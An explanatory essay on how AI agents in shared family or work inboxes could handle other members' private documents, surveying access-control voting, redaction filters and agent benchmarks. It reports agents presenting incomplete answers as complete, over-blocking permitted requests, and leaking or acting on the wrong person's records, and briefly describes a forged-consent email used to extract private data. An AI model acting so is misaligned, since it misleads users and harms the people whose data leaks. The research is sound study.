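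Letting the owner decide would be worse for Ben, because Ana owns everything in the inbox. It also wouldn't help Mia or release the statement. Letting the person described decide works for the invoice and the report, but the statement describes two people, who may disagree.

### Putting it to a vote

Social networks have the same problem with photos. One person uploads a picture of three friends, and usually only the uploader can choose who sees it. Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013), in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, proposed giving a say to four kinds of people:

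- The **owner** is the person in whose space the item appears.
- The **contributor** is someone who posts an item in another person's space.
- A **stakeholder** is anyone tagged in the item.
- A **disseminator** is someone who reshares an item from another person's space in their own.

These roles only partly fit a family's papers. People don't tag each other in school reports as they do in photos, so the daughter, Mia, would not count as a stakeholder in hers and would have no vote.

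Everyone with a say makes two choices. They permit or refuse access for a particular viewer, which counts as 1 or 0, and they rate the item's sensitivity from 0 to 1. The system averages both:

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of people with a say, $v_i$ is person $i$'s vote and $s_i$ is that person's sensitivity rating. The system allows access only if $V$ is greater than $S$, so a more sensitive item needs more support.

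Suppose the invoice includes a session that Mia attended, and somebody has tagged her. Ana's agent proposes to send the invoice to the lender.

| Person | Role | Vote | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Owner | 1 (permit) | 0.25 |
| Mia | Stakeholder | 1 (permit) | 0.50 |
| Ben | Contributor | 0 (refuse) | 1.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.67** | **0.58** |

The agent may send the invoice, although Ben refused and gave the highest rating available. If Mia raises her rating to 0.75, the average sensitivity also becomes 0.67, creating a tie. A tie counts as a refusal, so the agent can't send the invoice, even though Mia still voted to send it.

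Ben's privacy therefore depends on how sensitive other people consider his counselling. If only two people vote, a refusal with a rating of 1.00 always wins. With three voters, it wins only if the other two ratings average at least 0.50. In a team inbox with ten voters, the other nine ratings would have to average about 0.89, so a lone objector would have little chance.

The ratings are also easy to manipulate. After Mia's change, Ana could lower her rating from 0.25 to zero, which would bring the average back to 0.58 and allow the agent to send the invoice. Ana is voting on her own request, and without her the votes average 0.50 and the ratings 0.75, so the agent would not be allowed to send the invoice. But a rule that always excluded the requester would let Ben alone decide about the joint statement.

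Hu and colleagues considered how a group could manipulate the vote by tagging themselves in a photo, rating it as harmless and voting to show it widely. One of their remedies lets the owner exclude suspicious voters, which in the family inbox would let Ana exclude Ben.

### Consensus, majority and strength of feeling

The owner can also replace the sensitivity comparison with a fixed rule. The invoice would then fare as follows:

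| Rule | Does the invoice go to the lender? |
|---|---|
| The owner overrides everyone | Yes, because Ana permits it |
| Full consensus | No, because Ben refuses |
| Majority, meaning at least half | Yes, because two of three permit it |
| Strong majority, meaning more than two thirds | No, because two of three is exactly two thirds |

Full consensus protects Ben best, but it would also let him withhold the joint statement from the lender. Hu and colleagues consider full consensus too restrictive in many cases. In their example, four people appear in a photo and each allows only their own friends to see it. Three of them have many friends in common, but the fourth shares none with them. As a result, nobody can see the photo, even though the fourth person hardly cares who sees it.

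The rule for resharing is stricter. Both the original group and the person resharing an item must agree to give someone access, so the resharer can't loosen the group's decision. An agent could apply the same principle when it sends something to an outsider, so that Ana's wish to forward a paper wouldn't override a restriction the family had already agreed on.

To find out whether people liked having such controls, the researchers built a Facebook application for photos and surveyed 35 users. Participants rated Facebook's own settings, watched a video about the new application and then tried it. Based on 95 per cent confidence intervals, the average score for likeability and sense of control was at most 25 per cent for Facebook and at least 80 per cent for the application. For simplicity, the figures were at most 44 and at least 67 per cent. The result suggests that people want a say over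 items they don't own, but it is weak evidence for the voting formula because the survey didn't measure how people felt after losing a vote.

A later study compared voting rules with what people said they would do. Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, showed 50 participants ten photos each and asked them to imagine being one of the people pictured. Participants chose who should see each photo. The software then simulated a disagreement with the other people pictured about whether one particular person should see it, and participants said whether they would give way.

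Across the 500 cases, letting the uploader decide matched people's answers least often. Majority voting did slightly better, and a veto for anyone who objected did better than both. The researchers' own method matched most often. It estimates how strongly each person feels from how narrow an audience they chose and how close they are to the disputed viewer. If people feel strongly on both sides, the objectors win. If only one side feels strongly, that side wins, and if nobody does, the majority decides.

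This method would handle two of the family's papers well. Ben strongly objects to sharing the invoice and Ana doesn't particularly want to send it, so it would stay private. Ben might prefer not to share the joint statement, but Ana can't complete the application without it, so the agent would be allowed to use it. A household couldn't easily copy the method, though, because it relies on lists of online friends and scores for how close they are. The participants were also imagining the photos and the people they made concessions to, so conceding had no real consequences for them.

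Such and Criado object that Hu and colleagues let the uploader choose the voting rule, which makes the decision one-sided again. The objection is stronger in the family inbox, where Ana would choose the rule for judging her own requests.

Mehregan and Fong (2014), in *Design Patterns for Multiple Stakeholders in Social Computing*, agree that everyone with a stake should have a say, but doubt that ordinary users can understand the general schemes. They recommend protecting the parts of an item separately when different people have a stake in each part, which can make a vote unnecessary. In a photo, for example, the uploader controls who sees the picture, and each tagged person can further limit who sees their tag. On the invoice, Mia could have a say over the line about her session but not over the rest.

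Mehregan and Fong's solution doesn't cover items that several people wrote together and that must be treated as a whole. They accept that nothing can replace a general method of settling disagreements over such items. The joint statement raises a similar difficulty. Software could separate Ana's card payments from Ben's, but the balance describes both of them, and the lender will want to see it.

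### Restrictions that follow every copy

Intelligence agencies have long given the decision to whoever supplied the information. Under originator control, nobody may pass on a marked document without its originator's approval. US agencies first applied this rule to paper documents. *Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) explains how software can enforce it.

The originator is responsible for the information, while the owner created the file and can change its ordinary permissions. If Ana copied the invoice amount into a spreadsheet, she would own the spreadsheet, but Ben would still be the originator of the figure and his restrictions would apply to it. Park and Sandhu describe licences that let a recipient approve further recipients, so Ben could allow Ana to deal with the insurer without asking him each time.

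Enforcing restrictions outside a central system requires every recipient to have trusted software that refuses to open the material without a licence. Thomas and Sandhu (2004), in *Towards a Multi-dimensional Characterization of Dissemination Control*, point out that withdrawing permission is often difficult once recipients have their own copies. In a family drive, Ben's restrictions might bind Ana's agent, but they wouldn't affect a PDF she had already downloaded.

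The main objection is that originators have too little reason to share. *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Shelby, 2002) criticised the CIA for failing to give other agencies the names of known terrorists inside the United States. It cited a witness who suggested that "ownership" of information should move from the people who collect it to the analysts who use it. In the household, that would mean letting Ana decide, because she needs the papers.

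The US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, argued in *Information Sharing*, a chapter of its report, that no agency owns the information it collects, because that information belongs to the government and officials hold it in trust. It accepted that limiting access is often right, but it didn't want the collecting agency to decide when. Agencies had held people responsible for security failures but not for failures to share, so refusing to share was safer for their staff.

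Ben's incentives are similar. He is harmed if the agent reveals his invoice, but if he refuses to release a payslip, Ana mainly has to deal with the lender. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ben wants the mortgage too and refusing could strain his relationship with Ana.

In 2006 the US National Security Agency tried to issue more of its counterterrorism reporting without the originator control (ORCON) marking. Dissemination rose by 75 per cent, according to an internal document in The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018). This suggests that originator control can restrict sharing considerably, but the figure doesn't show how much of the extra material was useful or should have stayed restricted.

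*A Model of Owner Controlled, Full-Provenance, Non-Persistent, High-Availability Information Sharing* (Peisert, Bishop and Talbot, 2017) tries to keep originator control while allowing for a duty to share. In its example, a patient may not need to know which of two equally effective treatments a doctor will use, but the doctor should still discuss the choice. Ben arguably has a similar duty with the joint statement, and a default that always followed the contributor's wishes would ignore it.

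### When private information has several owners

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed communication privacy management, a theory of how people decide what to reveal and what to conceal. In this theory, people believe they own private information about themselves. Her "information owner" is therefore closest to the person described, not to the account holder a storage service lists as the owner.

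When people confide in someone, they make that person a co-owner and expect them to follow certain rules. Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, list three kinds, and each has a counterpart in Ben's case:

- **Linkage rules** cover who else may know. Ben might accept the insurer but not the lender.
- **Permeability rules** cover how much others may know. The amount might be fine, but not the type of service.
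- **Control rules** cover how far a co-owner may decide alone. Ben might trust Ana to answer the insurer's questions but expect her to ask him about anyone else.

Ben never stated any of these rules, and that seems to be common. Petronio, Child and Hall explain in *Communication Privacy Management Theory* that people often assume others understand their expectations. They cite research that found that friends who talked about their mental health didn't always say who else could know and relied on the unspoken norms of the friendship. When expectations differ, they call the result turbulence, which can range from a small disruption to a complete breakdown.

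The theory also explains how two people can sincerely claim to own the same information. In one of Petronio and colleagues' examples, Jamie learns of a sexually transmitted infection and confronts Quinn, Jamie's only partner. Quinn tells other people about the conversation and argues that it concerns Quinn's health too. Ben and Mia would be in a similar position if the invoice listed a session they had attended together.

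Although Ana could always open the invoice, Ben never confided in her, so it isn't clear that she became a co-owner in Petronio's sense. If her agent shows her the invoice, she becomes one without Ben choosing that. However, the theory describes what people believe about their information and how they react when others break their rules. It doesn't establish whose claim should win, and Petronio and Child note that research is inconsistent on whether confidants follow the rules.

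### The case for each role

The contributor is convenient to rely on because they usually know why an item is in the shared space, and software can often find their name without reading the item. But the fact that someone uploaded a document about somebody else is a weak reason for letting them control it, as Mia's school report shows.

The owner's claim is strongest for decisions about the storage itself, such as who may join the drive and when to delete old files. Somebody has to make those decisions, and the owner can be held to account for them. But those decisions have little to do with whether Ana should see a counselling bill, and someone may own an account only because they signed up first.

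The person described usually has the most to lose from a disclosure, which is why Petronio's theory starts with them. Letting them decide is difficult in practice because software has to read the item first and may find many people in it. A bank statement might name a plumber, a landlord and a friend who repaid a loan, none of whom has an account in the family drive.

The person described shouldn't control every item. If an employee writes to the HR inbox to complain about a manager, the manager is a person described, and a veto would let him bury the complaint. The employee needs more protection than the manager does.

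For a household, the most defensible arrangement is probably to give the person described the main say over private details, and to let the contributor decide when the software can't identify that person. Anyone whose own money or legal obligations appear in a joint record should be able to get it, whoever uploaded it. Ben would then decide about the invoice, Mia would have a say over her report, and Ana could use the joint statement. Somebody would still have to recognise the joint records, though a family could do much of that by keeping them in one folder.

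In a work inbox, the employer also has a claim to decide, similar to the one the US commission made for the government. An employee who answers a customer's complaint does so for the company, and shouldn't be able to stop a colleague's agent from reading the exchange when the customer writes again. A rule that lets contributors decide would allow the employee to block that access whenever a colleague took over on the next shift.

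The employer's claim is weaker for private matters that reach the same inbox, such as an employee's message explaining an illness. Owning the mailbox doesn't give the company a reason to let every colleague learn the diagnosis. The commission's idea of holding information in trust is useful here because a trustee may use what it holds only for the purpose of the trust. Employment and data protection laws, which differ between countries, also limit what an employer may do.

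### When members don't have equal power

All these rules work best among people who can refuse each other safely. Such and Criado's method assumes that people don't mean to harm each other and will normally listen to objections. That may be reasonable for friends in a photo, but it doesn't hold in every family. *Our business, not the robot's*, a study of family conversations about household robots that draws on Petronio's theory, notes that privacy boundaries within families are closely tied to power and emotion.

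Parents usually decide what others learn about a child. *Mindful sharenting*, on how parents post about their children online, describes parents who try to include the child in the decision when they can. A vote would give Mia little protection. If both parents voted to send her report to the grandparents and rated its sensitivity at 0.25, and Mia refused and rated it at 1.00, the average sensitivity would be only 0.50, below the 0.67 share of votes in favor. A veto would give her too much control, since she could hide a failing grade from the people responsible for her.

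A better approach would have separate rules for reading information within the household and passing it on to others. Ana and Ben could see the school report, but an agent would need Mia's agreement before quoting it to relatives. Mia is old enough to have a weekend job, so she can probably make that decision herself. For a six-year-old, the parents would have to decide.

Dependence can continue into adulthood. Petronio and Child describe a study of young women covered by their parents' health insurance. The women accepted that their parents, as policyholders, had a right to the information, but feared their parents would learn that they had used stigmatised services. They delayed care, paid for treatment that the insurance would have covered, and deceived their parents. Ben is his wife's equal, not her dependant, but he might react similarly. If he expected Ana's agent to surface health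 bills, he could stop forwarding them and lose the insurance money.

A controlling partner can abuse any of these rules. If Ben controlled the family's money, a contributor rule would let him keep Ana from seeing the joint statements she might need in order to leave. An owner rule would favour whichever of them had set up the accounts. Letting the person described decide would help only if that person could refuse freely, and a partner who demands to see a phone can also demand consent. A visible refusal may be dangerous, and so may a notice that reveals what someone has been looking for. Separate accounts that the partner can't open would protect someone in this position better than any rule for an agent in a shared space.

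Members who leave a shared drive lose access, but their documents remain. If Ben moved out, Ana would still have his payslips and the invoice, and he might have no way to see or remove them. His restrictions on private items should stay in place after he leaves, because his health is still private. Both of them would still need the joint tax and bank records, so neither should be able to lock the other out of those.

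Under full consensus, everything that needed Ben's permission would stay locked for good after his death, including papers that Ana needed to settle his affairs. In the design by Peisert and colleagues, originators can choose in advance whether, when they die, their data should become available to everyone, go to a particular group or disappear. They can also let someone take over if there is proof that they are incapacitated. The design is a theoretical model, but a family drive could ask each member the same questions when they join.

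Most people would probably skip the questions, so the drive would still need a default. It could release financial papers to whoever is handling the estate and keep health and personal correspondence closed, which seems a reasonable guess at what most people would want. The invoice is both a financial paper and a health one. If Ben died before making his insurance claim, his executor might need the date, the amount and enough detail to satisfy the insurer.

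## What does withholding or redacting by default protect, and what does it cost?

Suppose the family agrees that Ben decides what happens to his counselling invoice, and he wants it kept out of Ana's mortgage search. The agent could respect his wish in at least five ways.

| Form | What the agent reads | What Ana sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieving the invoice | Nothing | An answer without it |
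| Retrieving it but not showing it | The whole invoice | An answer without it |
| Reporting that something is missing | Nothing, or the whole invoice | "One item from Ben withheld" |
| Showing a masked version | The whole invoice, unless another tool masks it first | The date and amount, with the practice and service blacked out |
| Giving only the fact the task needs | The whole invoice, unless another tool extracts the fact | A monthly outgoing, with no document behind it |

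Ana can't distinguish the first two, but only the first keeps the invoice's text out of stored chats and memory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after retrieval the easiest method to build and the weakest, because a single faulty filter lets the text through to the model. Filtering during the search is safer, but changing the policy means relabeling every stored piece of text. A separate store isolates text most strongly but requires duplicate files. The family would need a health folder that Ana's agent can't open, and Ben would have to remember to use it.

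An agent may also leave out the invoice because it didn't find it. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants kept a person's protected facts from people who shouldn't have them. When they did, it was mostly because they hadn't retrieved the fact, not because they had applied a permission, so better search would remove that protection. With one keyword-based search method, the conversation containing the fact was outside the top ten results for 76.7 per cent of the questions.

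### Hidden records and wrong actions

Withholding an item can make an answer incomplete, and it can also make an agent do the wrong thing. Suppose Ana asks her agent to cancel "the dentist's appointment", meaning Mia's. The agent withholds Mia's confirmation because Ben forwarded it to the family inbox. The only confirmation it can see is for Ana's own appointment, so it cancels that one.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of mistake. It covers search tools, not privacy defaults, but a missing record misleads an agent in the same way whatever the reason for its absence. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, on the assumption that there is only one, but two reservations carry that name. Under the paper's standard, an agent may act only if it has seen that the assumption holds, the user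 has settled the doubt, or it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

They also proved a limit on what any agent can do. Let $a_1$ be the probability that an agent acts before asking a question when one record matches, and $a_2$ the probability when two match. If everything the agent may look up returns the same results in both cases, then

$$a_1 = a_2$$

This holds for every model and every set of instructions. A warning in the prompt can make the agent more cautious, but the agent will be just as cautious when there is nothing to worry about.

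The researchers then ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 earlier models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). Each agent could search, open a record and take one irreversible action. The table shows how often agents acted without asking.

| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
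| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models did so well with a count because they always opened the second record before deciding. Ana's agent couldn't open a withheld item, so the note is probably the closer comparison. But with the note, the newest models mostly stopped even when only one record matched. If every search in the family inbox showed the line "some items may be hidden", a careful agent would keep interrupting Ana for no reason.

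A count was more useful when the user had made a claim about the record itself. In another set of tasks, the user made a false claim of this kind, such as saying that a folder to be deleted was empty when it held one item. Among 27 earlier models that usually acted when the claim was true, agents went ahead in 28 per cent of runs when the tool gave only a count and 29 per cent when it listed the item. The newest models never went ahead. This is encouraging for private files, because a drive could stop Ana's agent from deleting a folder by reporting that it holds one file, without revealing that the file is Ben's or what it contains.

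### Four ways to look up a customer

Zhao and colleagues also tested the problem in tau-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles customer service for a shop. They took 87 tasks and gave each customer a namesake with the same postcode. Thirteen earlier models served as the agent, and another model played the customer, who knew their own street address. The researchers compared four versions of the tool that finds an account:

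| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the namesake's data | Named the namesake's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the house number partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| An account only after the street matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

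These figures are averages across both orders in which the database could list the two customers. When the namesake came first, agents using the original lookup changed the wrong account in 25.8 per cent of conversations and revealed the namesake's data in 92.0 per cent. Without a namesake, agents completed 66.0 per cent of tasks.

Showing every match helped agents avoid the wrong account, but they often read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. The masked list largely prevented that, but agents still revealed the street names it left visible when they asked customers to choose between addresses such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street". Ana's agent might do the same with a masked invoice by asking whether she meant the one from Ben dated 4 March.

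In the last version, the shop's server compared the street the customer gave with both accounts and returned only the one that matched. The agent never received the other record, so it could not reveal it. The three zeros follow from this design as long as customers know their street and answer truthfully, so the more informative result is that completion stayed high. Anyone else who knows the street would also pass the check. Family members all know it, so a household version would prevent mistakes better than it would prevent snooping. In the dentist example, the tool could require a name and a date, compare them with all the confirmations, and cancel nothing until one matched.

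The newest models also made these mistakes. When the lookup returned only the first match and the namesake was listed first, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. Neither did so when the lookup returned every match.

The researchers created the namesakes themselves, and such clashes may be rare in practice. Of the 418 lookup tools they surveyed, only four clearly returned just the first of several matching records. But a default that silently withholds other members' items would also leave out matching records, by design, whenever a hidden item matched the request.

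### Filters between the agent and the papers

The server's street check worked because it kept the other record away from the agent. Privacy filters are designed to do the same for whole collections of personal data. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early design, splits the work between two models. A "minimiser" reads the user's task and all the user's data, and selects what the task needs. A conversational model then deals with the outside party using only that selection. If the outsider asks for something else, the conversational model can't supply it and has to ask the user.

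The researchers tried this on invented profiles with 26 facts each, in tasks such as booking a restaurant table. An ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94 per cent of private facts against plain questions, but only 45 per cent when the outsider invented a reason for needing them. AirGapAgent protected about 97 per cent in both cases. It was less helpful, though, answering 89 per cent of appropriate plain questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary agent.

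The minimiser needs a precise description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as health care, average protection fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent. "Gather everything for the mortgage" is more specific, but it still doesn't specify whether a counselling bill counts as a regular outgoing.

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, PrivacyChecker, which instructs the model to list every flow of information the task would involve, using the five facts from contextual integrity, and to judge each flow before writing. For the invoice, sending the amount to the lender would be one flow and sending the type of service would be another. If the model judges a flow inappropriate, it leaves the information out or makes it vaguer. Over 493 test cases, GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent, while its average helpfulness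 fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The researchers examined the 36 leaks that remained when PrivacyChecker was used with another model, DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model had wrongly judged the flow acceptable. In 11, it had judged correctly but leaked the information anyway. It could still leak the information because PrivacyChecker, in this test, was a set of instructions to a model that could see all the text. AirGapAgent prevents this mistake for any information it withholds from its conversational model.

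A third approach cleans the document before the agent reads it. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) created training examples by splitting invented records into short passages, finding the passages that mentioned a chosen detail, and deleting the detail or making it less exact, such as changing "March 3rd" to "early March". They used these examples to train models small enough to run on a person's own device, so the original needn't go to an outside company. Such a model could remove the practice and the service from Ben's invoice and keep the amount, but someone has to tell it to.

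In tests by Gupta and colleagues, agents using the PrivacyChecker or Privasis filter lost about a fifth of the facts they needed. *Minim* (2026) goes further, removing even harmless material if the task doesn't need it. It cut its measure of leakage by 89.9 per cent compared with showing the agent everything, but kept only about 12 per cent of the material in full or simplified form. That may be fine for clicking through a website, but it would be risky for a mortgage, where Ana may not know what the lender needs until it returns her application.

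### What automatic redaction misses

Kim and colleagues counted a record as a success only if the model removed and kept exactly what it was supposed to. On 1,042 ordinary records, GPT-5 succeeded 70.1 per cent of the time and the best of their own small models 72.5 per cent. On 1,149 harder records, no model succeeded more than 13.1 per cent of the time. The scores on ordinary records may be too high, because the researchers chose those records from ones that their own step-by-step method had already cleaned perfectly.

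The models removed most of the individual details in ordinary records, about nine in ten for GPT-5, but often missed one. In 67.4 per cent of GPT-5's leaks, the exact words were still in the text. The models had the most trouble with names and dates, and financial and health records were the two most common types among GPT-5's failures. The dataset includes a psychotherapy billing statement, which is close to what Ben forwarded. Newer models may do better, but Ana could still learn what was meant to be hidden from a single missed line.

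Simpler tools have more predictable gaps. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) explains that fixed patterns can find email addresses and phone numbers but can't recognise a name they haven't seen, so they would miss "Oak Street Practice". Software trained to find names misses some too. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which tests tools that hide race-related details in criminal cases, found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6 per cent of sampled cases. If Ben had scanned a paper invoice, the software would also have to read the image correctly. *LeakageBench* (2026) lists text recognition errors, complicated layouts and repeated identifiers among the difficulties. An invoice might repeat the practice's name in the letterhead, the bank details and the footer.

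People also disagree about what should be redacted. *RedactionBench* (2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents and concluded that redaction that depends on context remains unsolved. Its 85 human participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4 per cent of the details that had to be redacted and 94.1 per cent of those that were safe to keep. For details that depended on context, agreement was 47.7 per cent. For example, most people would probably redact the word "counselling", but they might well disagree about the date of the session.

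### Working out what is missing

Even if the software removes the right words, a reader may be able to work out what was hidden. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents film ratings from the Netflix Prize dataset, which was released without names. In the version with the fewest clues, agents identified 79.2 per cent of the people, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In a separate test, agents sometimes linked records to individuals although nobody had asked them to.

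Ana can work out what the masked invoice is for much more easily, because she knows it is Ben's and she lives with him. If it shows a charge for every second Tuesday, and Ben is always out on those evenings, she may not need the name of the practice.

Giving her only the monthly outgoing removes the dates, but not every clue. Suppose the agent reports household outgoings of 3,140 a month and the papers Ana can see add up to 3,000. She can calculate that 140 is missing:

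$$3{,}140 - 3{,}000 = 140$$

She still wouldn't know what the money was for, which may be all the privacy Ben wants. The agent could hide the difference by rounding the total, but the lender might want an exact figure. Leaving the expense out would protect Ben's privacy better but make the application wrong.

### Incomplete answers and visible gaps

An answer can respect every restriction and still mislead the person who asked. Tallam (2026), in *Partial Evidence Bench*, measured this with 72 invented office tasks, most of which put an important document out of the agent's reach. In one, the visible papers support buying a company, while a restricted memo reveals a liability that nobody has insured. The main score counts how often an agent presents such an answer as complete:

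$$\text{misleading answers} = \frac{\text{incomplete tasks answered as if complete}}{\text{all incomplete tasks}}$$

A simple program designed to use the visible papers and never mention a gap inevitably misled 100 per cent of the time. Actual models did better. On company purchases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku misled in 28.6 per cent of incomplete tasks and GPT-4o in 4.8 per cent, while three other models never did. But in Tallam's worked example, a visible document states that restricted material exists. An agent searching Google Drive may get no such hint about files it isn't allowed to see.

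Tallam recommends a report that identifies the missing evidence and the conclusions it affects. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) offers similar options when a user is allowed to see only some of the relevant data. The agent can refuse, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask for a narrower question. In Ana's case, a useful report might read "Ben has a regular expense that isn't included, so the total is too low." This would prevent a false application, but it would also tell Ana that Ben is keeping an expense from her.

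How suspicious a notice of withheld items looks probably depends on how often she sees one. If the agent leaves out everything from other members, "16 items from Ben and Mia withheld" reveals little, since most of them are payslips and bank papers. If it withholds only sensitive items, she can infer from "one item from Ben withheld" that he has a secret. Saying nothing avoids this until she finds the invoice herself, when she may suspect that Ben and the agent worked together to hide it. None of these studies measured how couples or colleagues react to withheld items.

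One compromise is to end every answer with the same sentence, saying that the answer might leave out other members' private items. This reveals nothing about Ben and warns Ana to check. It suits answers better than actions, because in Zhao and colleagues' test a general note like this either had no effect on the agent or stopped it almost every time. Before the agent cancels or deletes something, the drive should check the hidden items too and interrupt only if one of them matters to that action.

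A default also has to be tolerable enough that people leave it on. When Thornton and colleagues let GPT-5.4 decide who could see each document in an invented clinic, it blocked 100 of the 259 requests it should have allowed. Ana would face something similar if a rule withheld 18 of her 40 items. She could turn the rule off, and Ben would lose his protection, perhaps without finding out. If the software didn't let her, she could collect the papers from the inbox by hand and come across the invoice while doing so.

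### Withholding only sensitive items

A narrower rule would withhold another member's item only if it is sensitive. If the system treats scans with no known contributor as somebody else's, this rule would hold back Ben's invoice and the letter from his doctor, and Ana would get the other 38 items, including every payslip. The best argument for the rule is that she would have far less reason to turn it off. But it depends on software that can recognise a sensitive document.

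Thornton and colleagues' results suggest that software can do part of this job. When they asked seven model setups to label 105 clinic documents, the models chose the right sensitivity category for 78 to 86 per cent of them, but the right list of people who could see the document for only 23 to 80 per cent. A document's text usually shows whether it concerns someone's health, but rarely who in a particular clinic or family should be allowed to read it. The family would therefore do better to set the rule itself, for example that health papers stay with the person they describe, and use the software only to find them.

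Models labelled nearly all records about subjects such as mental health correctly, but their mistakes clustered on documents with both medical and financial content, like the invoice. If the software filed the invoice under "financial", the agent would pass it to Ana as evidence of spending. The software could prevent this by letting a document belong to several categories and applying the strictest one's rule, but the agent would then withhold more papers that Ana needs.

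Labels can also change. When the researchers had each model label the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions differed between runs. Taking the majority label didn't reliably help, and with one model it led to more wrongful disclosures than any single run. An agent that classifies Ben's invoice afresh for each request might withhold it this week and show it the next. It would be safer to classify each item once, when it arrives, and let Ben correct the label.

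The lender needs Ben's bank statement, but the statement also lists his payments to the practice, so no single label for the whole document will work. The application is incomplete without the statement, but Ana can read the payments if the agent shows it to her. Masking those lines might work for Ana's copy, but a lender may well reject a redacted statement. Ben could send the original to the lender himself if somebody tells him the lender wants it.

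## When should the agent ask first, and whom?

The products described earlier seek approval only from the requester, Ana. Vendors tend to call this "asking first," but it doesn't give Ben a chance to agree or refuse.

### Asking the requester

An agent could stop at the counselling invoice and ask Ana, "This seems to be Ben's. Open it?" This adds little delay because she can answer in a second, but it protects Ben only if she says no, and she may not know why she should. If the prompt also shows the subject line, she learns what the invoice is for before she answers.

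A reminder to think of Ben might even make her less careful. Amon, Hasan and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing Photo Sharing Decisions on Social Media*, showed 379 people 98 captioned photos and asked how likely they were to share each one. Participants who were first cued to consider the privacy of the person in the photo said they were more likely to share than those who got no cue. The researchers asked another 100 people to explain their answers and found that the cue had led to a lack of concern for other people's privacy. Hasan, Bertenthal and colleagues (2021), in *Your Photo is so Funny that I don't Mind Violating Your Privacy*, found the effect again, but only among people who rarely use humour.

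The photos were internet memes, and participants presumably didn't know the people in them, so Ana may well show her husband more consideration. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a reminder works. The indicator that Harkous and Aberer tested did change users' choices, but it described the users' own files.

### Asking the contributor

If the agent asks Ben instead, he can refuse, allow only the amount, or let Ana but not the lender see the invoice. Ana has to wait for his answer, and Ben learns that she is working on something. They both know about a joint mortgage, but if Ana wanted the same papers for a divorce solicitor, the request could warn Ben before she was ready, and in an abusive relationship it could put her in danger.

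The answer also has to come from Ben himself. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) used a language model to refine instructions for agents that guard private information and for agents that try to extract it. In one attack, an email opened with a forged forwarded message in which the person concerned appeared to consent. Under the refined instructions, the guarding agent could not accept second-hand consent. It had to message the person directly, wait for a reply, and tell the requester only that it was awaiting confirmation.

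The household's agent therefore shouldn't send its question to the family inbox, where Ana could read about the invoice and answer yes in Ben's name. It should use an account that only Ben opens, though a family with one shared login may not have one.

### Wording a request that gives little away

Careless wording can reveal the item to Ana or her plans to Ben.

| Request | What the reader learns |
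|---|---|
| To Ana: "Open Ben's counselling invoice?" | The secret itself |
| To Ana: "Waiting for Ben to reply about one item." | Ben may have something to hide |
| To Ana: "Some results may arrive later." | Very little, if every search ends this way |
| To Ben: "Ana wants your counselling invoice for a mortgage. Allow?" | Who is asking, and why |
| To Ben: "May a member's agent use the amount in the message you forwarded on 4 March? It would stay in the family." | Somebody's agent has come across the message |

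The last version identifies the message by its date, so anyone who glances at Ben's phone learns nothing about counselling. It also leaves out Ana's name and purpose. In a family of three, Ben will probably guess who asked, but the requester would be harder to guess in a team of 20.

Hiding the purpose makes it harder for Ben to decide. Under contextual integrity, he needs to know who will receive the information and on what condition. The agent could give a general description, such as "household finances, staying in the family", and ask again before anything goes to the lender.

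The agent should get new permission for each outside recipient. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that gives a user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table. If the booking fails, the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first one already has the address. If Ben agrees to send his bank statement to one lender, the agent shouldn't treat that as permission to send it to five others. The paper also warns that when someone withdraws consent partway through a task, other agents may continue as if they still had it.

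Asking for permission before anyone has a task reveals the least. When Ben forwards the invoice, the mail system could ask him whether other members' agents may read it. This would reveal nothing about Ana's plans, and she would never have to wait for his answer. But Ben would have to decide about uses he can't foresee. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness in permissions that an app requests at installation.

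### When a question is worth its cost

A simple model compares showing an item, withholding it and asking Ben about it. Let $v$ be the item's value to Ana, $L$ the harm if she sees it against Ben's wish, $p$ the chance that he would object, and $c$ the cost of asking, which includes his attention and her wait. The options are worth:

$$\text{show} = v - pL \qquad \text{withhold} = 0 \qquad \text{ask} = (1-p)v - c$$

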